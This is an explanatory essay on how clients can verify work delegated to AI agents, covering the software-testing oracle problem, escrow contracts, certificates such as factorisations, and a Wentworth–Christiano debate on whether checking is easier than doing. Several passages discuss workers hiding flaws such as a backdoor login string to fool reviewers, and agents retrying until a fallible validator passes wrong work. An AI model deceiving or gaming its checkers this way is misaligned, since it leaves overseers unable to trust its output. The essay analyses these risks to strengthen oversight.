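# Who can verify an AI agent's work: the contractor model and the oracle problem

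## Client, worker, checker and oracle

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a spreadsheet. People and companies now give agents whole pieces of work, much as they would an outside firm, and somebody then has to decide whether the finished product is right. This can take seconds, but for a good deal of valuable work it takes about as long as doing the job, and sometimes nobody has a dependable way to decide. Software testers met this difficulty decades before language models existed, and they call it the oracle problem.

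### Who could say whether the spreadsheet is right?

The essay *Agents can't check their own work* starts with a user who asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to build a financial model in Excel that projects a company's revenue and costs from a set of assumptions. The workbook has a sensible structure, and its formulas seem to link together correctly. The user could read every formula, but then might as well have built the model alone. A user who sends the workbook on unread risks missing a strange assumption somewhere in it.

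The user could pay an accountant to go through the workbook. A short program could confirm that the balance sheet balances and that no formula returns an error, but not that the growth rate is sensible. A second AI model could read the file and give an opinion, but the user would then have to decide how far to trust it.

The essay's more worrying point is that users can delegate work without deciding exactly what they want. Someone who builds a financial model cell by cell has to settle each assumption along the way, while someone who types a loose request skips those decisions and so has nothing to check the result against. If the request doesn't specify whether revenue counts when a customer signs or when the customer pays, even a careful reading can't show that the revenue column is right, because the user hasn't chosen which rule to apply. The essay argues from experience rather than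 measurements, but this point hardly needs them.

The client is the person, firm or agent that hands over the task and must decide whether to accept the result. The worker, here the AI agent, does the task. The checker judges the result and may be the client, a hired expert, a program or another model. One party can fill two roles. For example, a user who reads every cell of a spreadsheet the agent produced is both client and checker.

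In the contractor model, the client treats the agent as an outside contractor, binds it with a written specification (a statement of what the result must be or do) and judges it on what it delivers. Google has proposed a format for contracts of this kind. The model spares the client from having to understand how the agent works, but it makes nearly everything depend on the check at the end.

*Diagon* (2026) describes a test market of this kind in which AI agents fill every role. An agent posts a task, other agents submit sealed bids with a price and a short proposal, and the winner does the work. The posting agent then reviews the output and the contractor's market record, and chooses a payment between half of the winning bid and all of it, so even worthless work earns half. The researchers can measure the quality of the work because they score it against benchmarks, but a client with a new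 spreadsheet has no such score.

An agent can also be both a worker and a client. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a case where agent A hires B, and B passes part of the job to C. B checks C's part and obtains proof from C. A must then check B's own work and use a signed statement to confirm that B checked C's part properly. A therefore relies on B's check of C's work.

### The oracle in software testing

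*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a software test into four parts: an input, the program, the output, and the oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. Its example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false", which is correct because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The oracle can use this calendar rule to check the output. For most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort.

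The term "test oracle" goes back to a 1978 paper by the computer scientist William Howden. In a 1981 text quoted in DevelopSense's *Give Us Back Our Testing* (2015), Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking test output, such as a table of values, a hand calculation, a simulation, or an informal description of what the program should do. This definition is broad enough to include a person checking output against a requirements document, or an accountant checking figures by hand.

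In a 1982 paper, Elaine Weyuker argued that testers seldom have an oracle, because either none exists or they cannot get hold of it in practice. They make do with partial knowledge. A tester who cannot multiply 1.465732 by 2.74312 in her head still knows that 7,000,000 is wrong. Weyuker gave the name "non-testable programs" to programs that people write to find an answer they do not already know. Much delegated work is non-testable in this sense. A client commissions a market forecast, for example, because the client does not have one.

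*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) is the standard survey of the subject. It covers 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. Most concern oracles that testers can write down or derive from an existing artefact, and only 56 address how to cope when no automated oracle is available. Barr and colleagues also noted that researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, but none of that progress helped anyone decide whether the resulting outputs were correct. Anyone who uses agents will recognise this imbalance. When no automated oracle was available, the last resort was a person, whose time costs money.

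An accident reported in Ballı (2026), *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, shows how much depends on having an oracle that is easy to consult. Ballı was measuring how well AI models, acting as judges, tell a true answer from a made-up one, and had another model write the made-up answers. By mistake, a length limit meant for the judges' one-word replies also applied to the writing model and cut many of its Turkish answers to a few words. One judge then picked the true answer about 64% of the time in Turkish, against 96% in English. The gap appeared with 50 items and again with 500, and Ballı had a causal explanation for it, but it was an artefact. Reading the raw answers revealed the fault, which none of the statistical checks had found, and the gap disappeared once Ballı corrected the limit.

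Ballı then built a second collection, in which a program made each false sentence by changing the first number in a true one, and rigged the program to fail silently on 20 of 50 sentences. Comparing each sentence with its original caught every failure at no cost. The false answers that the model had made up had no correct originals, so somebody had to read them. For agents' work, the oracle problem is that many tasks have no oracle that is both reliable and cheaper than redoing the work.

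According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), agents make the oracle problem worse. A conventional program should give one output for one input, so a tester can often write that output down beforehand. An agent may give different acceptable answers to the same request on different days, just as two good analysts would build different spreadsheets. An answer that suits a product manager also may not suit a technical lead. A checker therefore has to tolerate acceptable variation and still catch real failures.

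DevelopSense objects to the whole vocabulary. It argues that comparing output with an expected result is only the part of testing that a machine can do, and that testing in the ordinary sense includes exploring a thing and finding out what nobody thought to ask. That seems right, and it means an oracle's comparison can only catch departures from expectations that somebody had. The client still needs a verdict, though, because they have to accept the spreadsheet or send it back. Mughal and Bilal usefully suggest asking what one would point to in defending any such verdict. In just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed, all on oracles that involve language models, the oracle used no specification.

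### The oracle on a blockchain

"Oracle" has another technical meaning. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement, and a smart contract is a program on that ledger that moves money when its conditions hold. All the computers must reach the same result from the same data, so a smart contract cannot look something up on the internet. The *Oracles* page of Ethereum's developer documentation defines an oracle as an application that brings in outside information, such as an election result to settle a bet or weather data to pay out crop insurance.

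That field has its own "oracle problem", which is how to know whether information came from the right source, whether anyone altered it on the way, and whether the party supplying it has a reason to be honest. According to the documentation, paying for correct information does not guarantee honesty. In one remedy, several reporters put down deposits and vote, and those who vote against the majority lose money. Reporters can still copy one another or follow the majority without checking the information themselves.

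The two meanings of "oracle" are quite different. A blockchain oracle reports a fact to a contract, such as a public election result, and the difficulty is in reporting it faithfully. A tester's oracle has to judge whether something is correct, such as a financial model, and that judgment can be wrong even if it is reported faithfully.

The contractor model and the oracle problem meet when agents work for pay. *RAILS* (2026) points out that a payment system transfers money without establishing whether the service was delivered. In one of its examples, a purchasing agent reads a specification, decides that a $40,000 part qualifies, and releases the money before anything has verified that judgment. A third party or a smart contract could hold the money in escrow until the work passes, but the contract would then need outside confirmation that it has passed. *The Agent Economy* (2026) calls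 this "Oracle Problem 2.0" and asks who will attest that an agent hired to maintain infrastructure or deliver goods has done so, when the verifier may be another automated system with no legal recourse behind it.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for Ethereum, defines a minimal version of this arrangement. The client locks the budget in a smart contract, and the worker, called the "provider", submits the work. The checker, called the "evaluator", is a single account that the client names at the outset, and it may be the client's own. Once the work is submitted, only the evaluator can mark the job complete, which pays the worker, or reject it, which refunds the client. If the deadline passes without a verdict, the client can reclaim the money. The contract receives only a short reference to the spreadsheet, such as a digital fingerprint of the file, so its only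 information about quality is the evaluator's verdict. That verdict is an oracle in both senses, because it judges the work and is also the outside fact that triggers payment.

Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject whatever it likes, and that the standard provides no appeal. In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, a developer who had run a similar system since December 2025 wrote that the evaluator is the truly complex part, especially for subjective tasks such as research and analysis. Another participant had three AI models from different companies judge the same items. The models were unanimous on 49 of 50 clear-cut items but split on 10 of 50 borderline ones, where a client has more need of agreement. Critics in the thread objected that the proposal is plain escrow with nothing specific to agents. They have a point, since escrow settles who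 holds the money while a verdict is pending but leaves the verdict to somebody else.

### When the checker is wrong

A checker can pass a wrong result, which is a false acceptance, or fail a correct one, which is a false rejection. Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* uses the testers' terms for these, "the miss" and "the false alarm", and takes examples of both from the tester Doug Hoffman. A program that adds 2 and 2 and returns 4 passes its test, though it took ten hours and is broken. A printer fails a test that allows it one minute, though it was correctly finishing a long document from another computer. Kaner concludes that an oracle can only help someone decide, and compares people who rely on it too literally to the characters in Greek tragedies who misread the oracle.

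Barr and colleagues define the same distinction formally. Let *G* be the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and let *D* be the actual checker. *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*) for every case *a*, so that it makes no false acceptances. It is complete if *G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*) for every case *a*, so that it makes no false rejections. A checker can easily be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything, but in general no checker is both. Outside trivial cases, nobody has access to *G*, so measuring how often a checker errs requires establishing the truth for a sample of cases by a better and usually more expensive method.

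Some invented figures illustrate how a checker's error rates affect a client. An agent completes 1,000 tasks and gets 800 right. Without a checker, 20% of the results the client receives are wrong. A checker that passes 95% of right results and 30% of wrong ones accepts 760 right results and 60 wrong ones, so 7.3% of the 820 accepted results are wrong. A laxer checker that passes the same share of right results but 60% of wrong ones accepts 120 wrong results, or 13.6% of the 880 it accepts.

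| Tasks the worker gets right, of 1,000 | Wrong results the checker passes | Right results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Errors among accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 30% | 760 | 60 | 7.3% |
| 800 | 60% | 760 | 120 | 13.6% |
| 400 | 30% | 380 | 180 | 32.1% |

If a worker gets a share *p* of tasks right, and the checker accepts a share *a* of right results and a share *b* of wrong ones, then the share of accepted results that are wrong is (1 − *p*)*b* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

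A client who knows only a checker's overall accuracy, such as "90%", cannot tell how much of the accepted work to trust. The stricter checker gives the correct verdict on 900 of the 1,000 tasks and the laxer one on 840, but the laxer one accepts twice as many errors. The share of accepted work that is wrong also depends on the worker. In the last row of the table, the stricter checker reviews an agent that gets only 400 tasks right, and nearly a third of the accepted work is wrong.

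With the 800-task agent, both checkers also reject 40 good results. How much that matters depends on the job. Rejecting a sound draft may only mean a second attempt. *RAILS* gives the example of a travel agent that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong week, where a false acceptance can't be undone. Under the draft Ethereum standard, however, a false rejection hurts the worker, which loses the whole fee.

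The possible checkers are the terms of the contract, automated tests, programs that check mathematical proofs, hired experts, people who know less than the worker, and other AI models.

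## Why checking can be as hard as doing the work

These checkers help a client only if judging the result takes less work than producing it. For some tasks it takes far less, and the standard example comes from cryptography.

### One multiplication

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. RSA numbers are products of this kind, published as factoring challenges. *New RSA number factored*, by the mathematician John Cook, explains that some are named for their length in digits and others for their length in bits. In September 2026 Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored the 260-digit RSA-260. The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics chip running for a day) and cost the equivalent of about $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). Later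 that month the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis factored the 896-bit RSA-896, which has 270 digits, with help from Claude and up to 2,048 high-end graphics chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People,” Germany* (2026).

Checking either result takes one multiplication. A laptop does it in a fraction of a second, and whoever runs it doesn't need to know how Weis or Lu found the factors, or to trust the AI that helped them. A careful checker would also confirm that the factors are prime, which is quick for numbers of this size.

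Computer scientists call evidence of this sort a certificate. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check quickly. For example, if the question is whether a number has a factor between 2 and 1,000,000, any factor in that range is a certificate. More exactly, a question is in NP if there is a program *V* such that, for every input *x*, the answer is yes if and only if *V*(*x*, *c*) accepts for some certificate *c*. The length of *c* and the running time of *V* must both grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of *x*.

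The class P contains the questions that a program can answer within such a time limit without a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, since the checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. Whether every question in NP is also in P is the P versus NP problem, which is still unsolved. Most researchers expect the answer to be no, which would mean that some questions in NP are much harder to answer than to check. Factoring may be one of them, but nobody has proved that it is hard, and estimates of how long it takes are based on the best published methods.

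A factorisation is easy to check because the factors themselves serve as a certificate. Suppose instead that a worker multiplies two large primes and delivers only the product, claiming that it has exactly two prime factors. The multiplication takes a moment, but the client has no known way to confirm the claim without factoring the number. For a 260-digit number, that means Lu's computation, which cost $414,000. If the worker also delivers the two primes, the client only has to multiply them.

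Membership in NP also doesn't guarantee a short certificate for the answer "no". Cook points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that finding a solution proves that one exists, but failing to find one may only mean that the search wasn't thorough enough. Some problems do have certificates for negative claims. In linear programming, a common kind of optimisation, a certificate can show that no better solution exists, so a phone can check a solution found by a powerful computer. But clients often want to know that a spreadsheet contains no mistakes or that a program has no security holes, and most claims like these have no known short certificate.

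A certificate also proves only the claim it was made for. In late November 2026, amid rumours that an AI lab had broken the much longer RSA keys in everyday use, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi said he had seen an unpublished Anthropic result and that it did not concern RSA. Freedom Bunker reports that he posted a digital fingerprint of the paper's title. Within an hour, someone else posted a title that gives the same fingerprint. Anyone can confirm the match instantly, but it doesn't show whether the paper's theorem is true.

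### A rule drawn from checkable problems

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), thinks many people infer too much from examples like factoring. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. So even if P and NP differ, that shows only that some of the problems that are easy to check are harder to solve than to check. His counterexample is checking whether a program ever stops running. Anyone can write a program that stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

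In the discussion of his post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth gives everyday examples of things that are hard to check. A shopper who wants the fridge that best serves their own long-term values can't write down a test that picks it out. If 100 people each build one part of an expensive product and the product fails, the person who made a connector may never learn whether it was at fault. A reader of a biology paper can look for signs of invented data, but the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to show that its result is right.

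One commenter replied that complexity theory doesn't apply to choosing a fridge, because nobody can state the problem precisely enough to make it a computational one. That seems right, but it doesn't make the client's check any easier, since a faster computer can speed up a slow check but can't run one that nobody can describe.

Another of Wentworth's cases fits the contractor model closely. A client building an app hires a contractor to write part of it. The contractor sends back a large piece of code in C, a language where small mistakes in handling memory can leave a program open to attack. The client wants to know whether the code does what it should and whether it has security holes.

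Running the app partly answers the first question. But each run tries one input, and the second question is about every input an attacker might send. Suppose the login routine also admits anyone who sends one particular 8-byte string. There are 2<sup>64</sup> possible 8-byte strings, so a client who tried a billion every second would need nearly 600 years to try them all. Reading the code is faster, but any line could hold the flaw, and following somebody else's code closely can take as long as writing it. One reason, according to a commenter in the same discussion, is that programmers can keep to techniques they understand, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever the programmer chose to do.

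The client could instead state in a mathematical language what the code must do, and have a program check a proof that it does so for every input. Wentworth objects that writing this statement takes as much work as writing the code, or more, and that the client often doesn't understand the requirement well enough to write it. A client who delegates only the coding may therefore be left with the harder part of the work. Even with a proof, he would expect a security specialist to distrust its assumptions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes the same difficulty in language models, which can apply a specification by judgment but have to generate one from scratch to write it.

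### Christiano's replies

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered Wentworth in several comment threads. He thinks people's confidence in checking comes mostly from everyday experience and little from complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Such experiences are common in the situations where people want to delegate.

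He answers the halting example with an analogy to a pile of sand. A worker who has to make a pile more than six inches tall can make one of twelve inches, and anybody can see that it passes. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments and a definition of "tall", but the client can ask for a taller one instead. Likewise, a client who receives a program that may or may not stop can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. This works wherever clear cases exist, though the client will sometimes reject work that meets the requirement.

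Wentworth replied that borderline cases are only part of the trouble. An adversary may be looking for work that will fool the client, who then has to guard against every possible trick. Wentworth argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty. He thought delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

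Christiano granted that someone defending software has to watch the whole program, while an attacker can concentrate on one spot. But checking a reported hole is usually easy. In the invented login routine, a second worker could report the 8-byte string as a certificate, and the client could confirm the flaw by trying it once. A client who can't find flaws could therefore hire others to find them, including AI models. Christiano had looked at results from the Underhanded C contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought lay people could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out.

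This helps a great deal, but when the searchers stop reporting flaws, the client still can't tell whether any remain. One reader of the exchange objected that a client needs good reason to believe "this is doing exactly what you want", and that finding and fixing one flaw after another doesn't provide it.

Wentworth also doubted that experience could settle the matter. If some flaws are hard to recognise even when pointed out, people would mostly miss them, so never having seen one proves little. Christiano suggested looking for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, in fields where the answer eventually becomes known. For instance, if two people disagree about a security hole, one of them can carry out the attack. This approach is more useful than arguing about flaws nobody can see, and later experiments on non-expert checkers are similar.

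### "Easier than doing" and "easy"

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Christiano to what he takes to be Christiano's belief that checking is generally easy. Commenters sympathetic to Christiano rejected this description. One wrote that their claim, that checking is easier than doing, is completely different.

Whether checking is easy is a separate question from whether it is easier than doing the work. If a job takes 1,000 hours and an audit takes 400, checking is easier than doing the job, but a client with 20 hours to spare still can't check it. If a job takes two minutes and checking it takes three, checking is easy even though it takes longer than the job.

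Wentworth says that if he picked a random object in his house, such as the keyboard or the fridge, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find faults he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. A badly placed chair or screen gives him a sore neck hours later, and he has to investigate to find the cause. The commenter replied that hidden faults in a fridge matter to the argument only if building a better fridge from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Both have a point, because a person does better to buy a chair than to make one, but may still miss a fault that causes a sore neck.

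For most purchases that is tolerable, but Wentworth is concerned with work where it isn't. He argues that people can't outsource the job of making an AI system safe if even one property of the system is both necessary for human survival and hard to check. He says he is not claiming that most important properties are hard to check. On a smaller scale, the client can check the app's menus and speed and still lose the business to one security hole.

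### What the client doesn't know

Wentworth illustrates a separate argument about the client with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and others in transparent ink. The client doesn't realise that the request makes no sense, and the expert can't make the client understand this.

Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main limit on outsourcing work the client couldn't do. An ignorant client doesn't know what to ask for and can't tell a real expert from a confident charlatan. The client also often doesn't notice when the result is bad, and so can't fix it by trial and error. Better software for communicating with the expert would help somewhat, but its designer would need to know which misunderstandings to prevent. Wentworth advises clients to learn the subject themselves and thinks even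 partial knowledge helps.

Critics replied that this argument proves too much, since Tim Cook couldn't design an iPhone, yet Apple sells them. Wentworth answered that when outsourcing works, it is usually for some reason other than the client's ability to check. The client may be able to do the work personally, may only need to keep up appearances, or may be buying a fairly standard product, so that other experts notice mistakes, as doctors do with one another. His example of failure was his uncle, who runs a septic business and hired someone to write a simple app to track customers, which turned out to be a mess. A commenter objected that people don't need to know how to code to see that an app is slow and buggy. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle couldn't afford to pay one developer after another for a whole app until he found a competent one.

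Another commenter proposed three conditions under which a non-expert can outsource a project:

- **Verifiable:** a non-expert can easily tell whether the project as a whole succeeded.
- **Bounty-compatible:** the client can announce a credible and sufficient reward for a result that the client is able to describe.
- **Achievable:** some group of experts can gather the resources to do it.

By this standard, John F. Kennedy could have commissioned the Moon landing without understanding rockets, because everyone could see the astronauts land and return. The uncle's app project didn't meet the second condition, because he paid for effort rather than results and couldn't describe what would satisfy him. Louis XV had money and status to offer for a smallpox vaccine, but there was no standard way at the time to test whether a treatment worked.

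The conditions are a good guide to which jobs a non-expert can safely hand over, but the first assumes what is in dispute. A safe return from the Moon confirms nearly everything the client cared about, but an app can have working screens and still be insecure. The commenter accepted that no reliable check yet exists for AI alignment, and concluded that if people can't outsource that research to AI, they can't do it themselves either. Wentworth answered that people can verify more as they learn.

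### Which tasks AI learns to do

Whether people can check a task also affects how good AI becomes at it. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and strengthening whatever scored well, so it needs a check that can run repeatedly. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he calls the "verifier's law". He calls a task verifiable if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks quality, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

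Wei gives no way to measure either side of this "law", so "proportional" is imprecise. His evidence is that almost all popular benchmarks of the past ten years had the first four properties, and that AI has solved most benchmarks so far. But Wei also says that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, so this record has the selection problem that Wentworth complains about and can't show how AI does on tasks that are hard to check.

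Wei acknowledges that checking can be as hard as doing the work, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. He counts a website like Instagram as easy to check because any lay person can quickly see whether it works. Here he overlooks the problem in Wentworth's C code, since a lay person can't tell from seeing the pages load whether a stranger could read the private messages.

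Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases spares a programmer from reading the code, but someone has to produce the key and the tests first. In one of the threads, Christiano said that recognising a good encryption system is clearly easier than inventing one. Another participant replied that learning to recognise good systems, by discovering the attacks they must resist, had taken people far longer than designing AES, a widely used cipher. He guessed that the design took perhaps a tenth of the time. Both could be right, since checking one more cipher takes little work once others have learned how.

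Several studies compare how well language models do a task with how well they check it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cautions that researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for several distinct phenomena. A model may recognise a fact it can't recall, much as a person might recognise a name on a list. A true-or-false verdict is also much shorter than a full answer, where each extra word is another chance to make a mistake.

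*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counts how often models use tools such as a search engine on questions that require long web searches. By this measure, most answers were easier to check than to find, and the difference grew with the difficulty of the question. This is encouraging for clients who commission research, at least when the question states conditions that an answer must meet.

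*Hard2Verify* (2025) tests models on difficult open-ended mathematics. Three models wrote solutions, human annotators marked each step, and each model then judged its own steps. The share of steps a model judged correctly was consistently higher than the share it had got right. This shows only that the models did better than blind approval, because a model that approved every step would judge correctly exactly the steps it had got right.

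Some work, such as creative writing, has no exact check, so a model can only estimate its quality. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that choosing outputs by such an estimate raises their expected quality but does not guarantee that any of them is correct.

### Research that people can evaluate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks which kinds of research people could safely hand to AI, and sorts them by how others can evaluate the work. In some research, evaluators can measure improvement with a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text. In ordinary empirical science, they must also judge whether an experiment was informative and how to interpret it, but they can run more experiments and check the mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy, futurism and part of AI alignment, they can only think and argue. He considers the human record fairly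 strong in empirical science and weak in conceptual research, where disagreements persist. The classification doesn't depend on how clever the work is. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because others could test its predictions.

Carlsmith also distinguishes judging an output from judging the process behind it. People trust a colleague's research partly because they have reason to think the colleague is honestly trying to get it right. They may have less reason to think this of an AI system, so they have to examine its output more closely.

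Wentworth objected that empirical science depends on conceptual work too. He had looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found one figure of about 1 millisecond and another of about 10. He thought the error lay in an assumption about what one of the figures measured, so repeating the experiments would confirm both. A scientist can usually check such an error if an AI reviewer points it out, but can't check the reviewer's claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that other sciences face the same difficulty, and that there is plenty of money to be made by solving it for them.

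Many of these claims are compatible. For most of what people buy, checking the work can cost less than doing it and still cost more than the client can afford. Checking can also miss the one property that matters. A reported flaw can be easy to confirm even when nobody can show that no flaws remain.

The remaining dispute is about how well a careful client can resist work designed to persuade. Wentworth argues that only a tiny fraction of the proposals that would convince a reviewer are also correct, because correctness is a demanding extra condition. Christiano replied that the same argument applies to proposals by human authors, and that it leaves out how good the reviewer is. He agrees that fooling someone in a short review is easier than doing good work. But he thinks doing good work quickly becomes easier in a long review with informed critics looking for flaws, depending on the kind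 of work. Neither offers a measurement of how long the review would have to be.

### What checking costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn these questions into a model of costs. They place all tasks on a scale from 0 to 1 according to how hard they are to automate. In the simplified version of the model, the cost of automating task *i* is

*c*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) = *i* / *K*,

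where *K* stands for computing power combined with accumulated knowledge. The cost of having a person check the result is

*c*<sub>H</sub>(*i*) = *w* · *t*(*i*) / *S*,

where *w* is the wage, *t*(*i*) is the time before the truth about the result comes out, and *S* is the checker's stock of experience. The time *t* is milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for a venture capital investment. It counts as a cost even if the checker spends only an hour reading, because the checker remains responsible until the outcome is known.

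An agent is worth using when *c*<sub>A</sub> is below the wage *w*, and a check is affordable when *c*<sub>H</sub> is below a budget *B*. These two conditions divide tasks into four regimes. The examples in the table are not from the paper.

| Regime | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | A routine calculation with a known answer key |
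| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | A large piece of code that may hide security holes |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Settling a family's long-running quarrel |

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose, for illustration, that *w* = 1, *B* = 2, *S* = 2 and *t*(*i*) = 10*i*. People can afford to check the easiest 40% of tasks. If *K* = 0.6, agents can cheaply do the easiest 60%, and the gap is 20 percentage points. If *K* doubles, agents can cheaply do every task, but people can still afford to check only 40%, so the gap grows to 60 points.

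The gap can be zero even when nobody checks any of the agents' work. This would happen if agents could do only the easier half of all tasks and people could afford to check only the harder half. Catalini and colleagues recognise that the real danger lies in the share of tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone. But their equation for how AI systems drift away from human intentions uses the gap, so in this case it would give no pressure to drift.

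Some of the paper's conclusions follow from the formulas by algebra. As *K* grows without limit, agents can do every task. The share of tasks that agents do and people check can never exceed the share that people can check. Experience grows with time spent on routine work (*T*<sub>m</sub>) and simulated practice (*T*<sub>sim</sub>) and fades at a rate *d*, so it settles at (*T*<sub>m</sub> + *T*<sub>sim</sub>) / *d*. If agents take over the routine work that juniors used to learn from, and nobody adds practice to replace it, experience falls and checking becomes more expensive. The paper assumes that routine work shrinks as agents improve.

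The model predicts that the gap will widen mainly because computing power lowers the cost of doing every task but doesn't appear in the formula for human checking. The model therefore assumes that human checking stays slow unless somebody deliberately speeds it up, for example with better monitoring tools or more training. In the invented example, tools that doubled the effective value of *S* would let people check 80% of tasks. With *K* already doubled, the gap would shrink from 60 points back to 20. Whether AI will improve such tools as fast as it improves the agents is an empirical question.

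Hiring more experienced checkers may not make checking cheaper either. It does if the wage is fixed, but Catalini and colleagues also consider wages that rise faster than experience. If the wage grows as *S*<sup>1.5</sup>, where *S* is experience, a checker with four times the experience needs a quarter of the time but charges eight times as much per hour, so the check costs twice as much.

Computing power could also make checking easier if AI systems did it. The model allows for this, but assumes that an AI checker shares the worker's blind spots, and represents the resulting harm with a penalty factor much larger than 1. The warning that AI checkers create false confidence comes from that factor, which is assumed, not estimated from data.

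Catalini and colleagues also argue that a client can use an agent safely without fully specifying the task or understanding how the agent works, as long as the client can verify the outcome. They give protein folding and mathematical proofs as examples, and factoring is another. The argument works less well for the user of the Excel model, who never chose a rule for counting revenue and so can't verify that column no matter how much they check.

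## Contracts that state how the work will be checked

A written contract can at least make the client choose a rule for revenue before the agent starts. *Agents Companion* (Gulli, Nigam and colleagues, 2025), a Google guide for developers, sets out the contractor model in detail. People usually define an agent by a goal, some instructions, a list of tools and a few examples. Gulli and colleagues think this is enough for a demonstration but can leave the task underspecified, which may be one of the main reasons agents struggle to move from prototype to production. For complex, high-stakes work, they propose "contract adhering agents" instead.

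Computer scientists have used contracts to coordinate programs since the Contract Net Protocol of 1980, in which one program announces a task, others bid, and the first picks a winner. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) adds limits on how much an agent may consume and how long it may run. A meter and a clock can enforce these limits. Writing down what makes a result acceptable is much harder, and Google's contract requires the client to do it.

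### The terms of Google's contract

The table lists the contract's fields. The entries for the Excel model are invented.

| Field | Required? | Entry for the Excel model |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | Yes | Forecast monthly revenue, costs and cash for two years |
| Deliverables and specifications | Yes | One workbook. Revenue counts when a customer signs. Given last year's inputs, the cash forecast must come within 2% of last year's bank balances |
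| Scope | No | No tax forecast |
| Expected cost | Yes | $40 |
| Expected duration | Yes | Two hours |
| Input sources | No | Customer contracts, payroll, bank statements |
| Reporting and feedback | Yes | Questions on receipt, then a message every half hour |

Under "deliverables and specifications", the client must explain what they expect of the result and how to verify that it meets those expectations. The format has no field for who will verify it.

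The agent can then negotiate. It can say that part of the task is underspecified, the cost is too high, the job carries some risk, or it needs more data. For the user who never chose a revenue rule, the most valuable reply would be a question about that rule. But the agent isn't required to raise any of these points, and it has to notice the gap first. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, the Google DeepMind paper, warns that agents tend to go along with what they are told and may be reluctant to challenge a request.

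To carry out the contract, the agent produces several solutions, scores them, and revises them until they pass the "validators", the checks derived from the contract. Gulli and colleagues say this has worked extremely well in systems such as AlphaCode, which writes computer programs. It works less well if a validator makes mistakes. Suppose every attempt is wrong because the job is beyond the agent, and the validator passes 30% of wrong results. If each attempt fails in a new way, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or 97%. A client should therefore keep back at least one check that the agent can't run while it works.

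The agent gives feedback when it first reads the contract and then at the intervals the contract specifies. If the job is too complex, the agent can divide it into subcontracts, which use the same format and go into a work queue. Gulli and colleagues don't explain how to divide a job so that somebody can still check the work.

### Splitting a task until each part has a check

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes "contract-first decomposition", a rule that a client may delegate a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely. If part of the task is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the client keeps splitting it until each piece matches an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. The paper suggests skipping this procedure for short, routine, low-stakes jobs, where the negotiating and checking can cost more than the job is worth.

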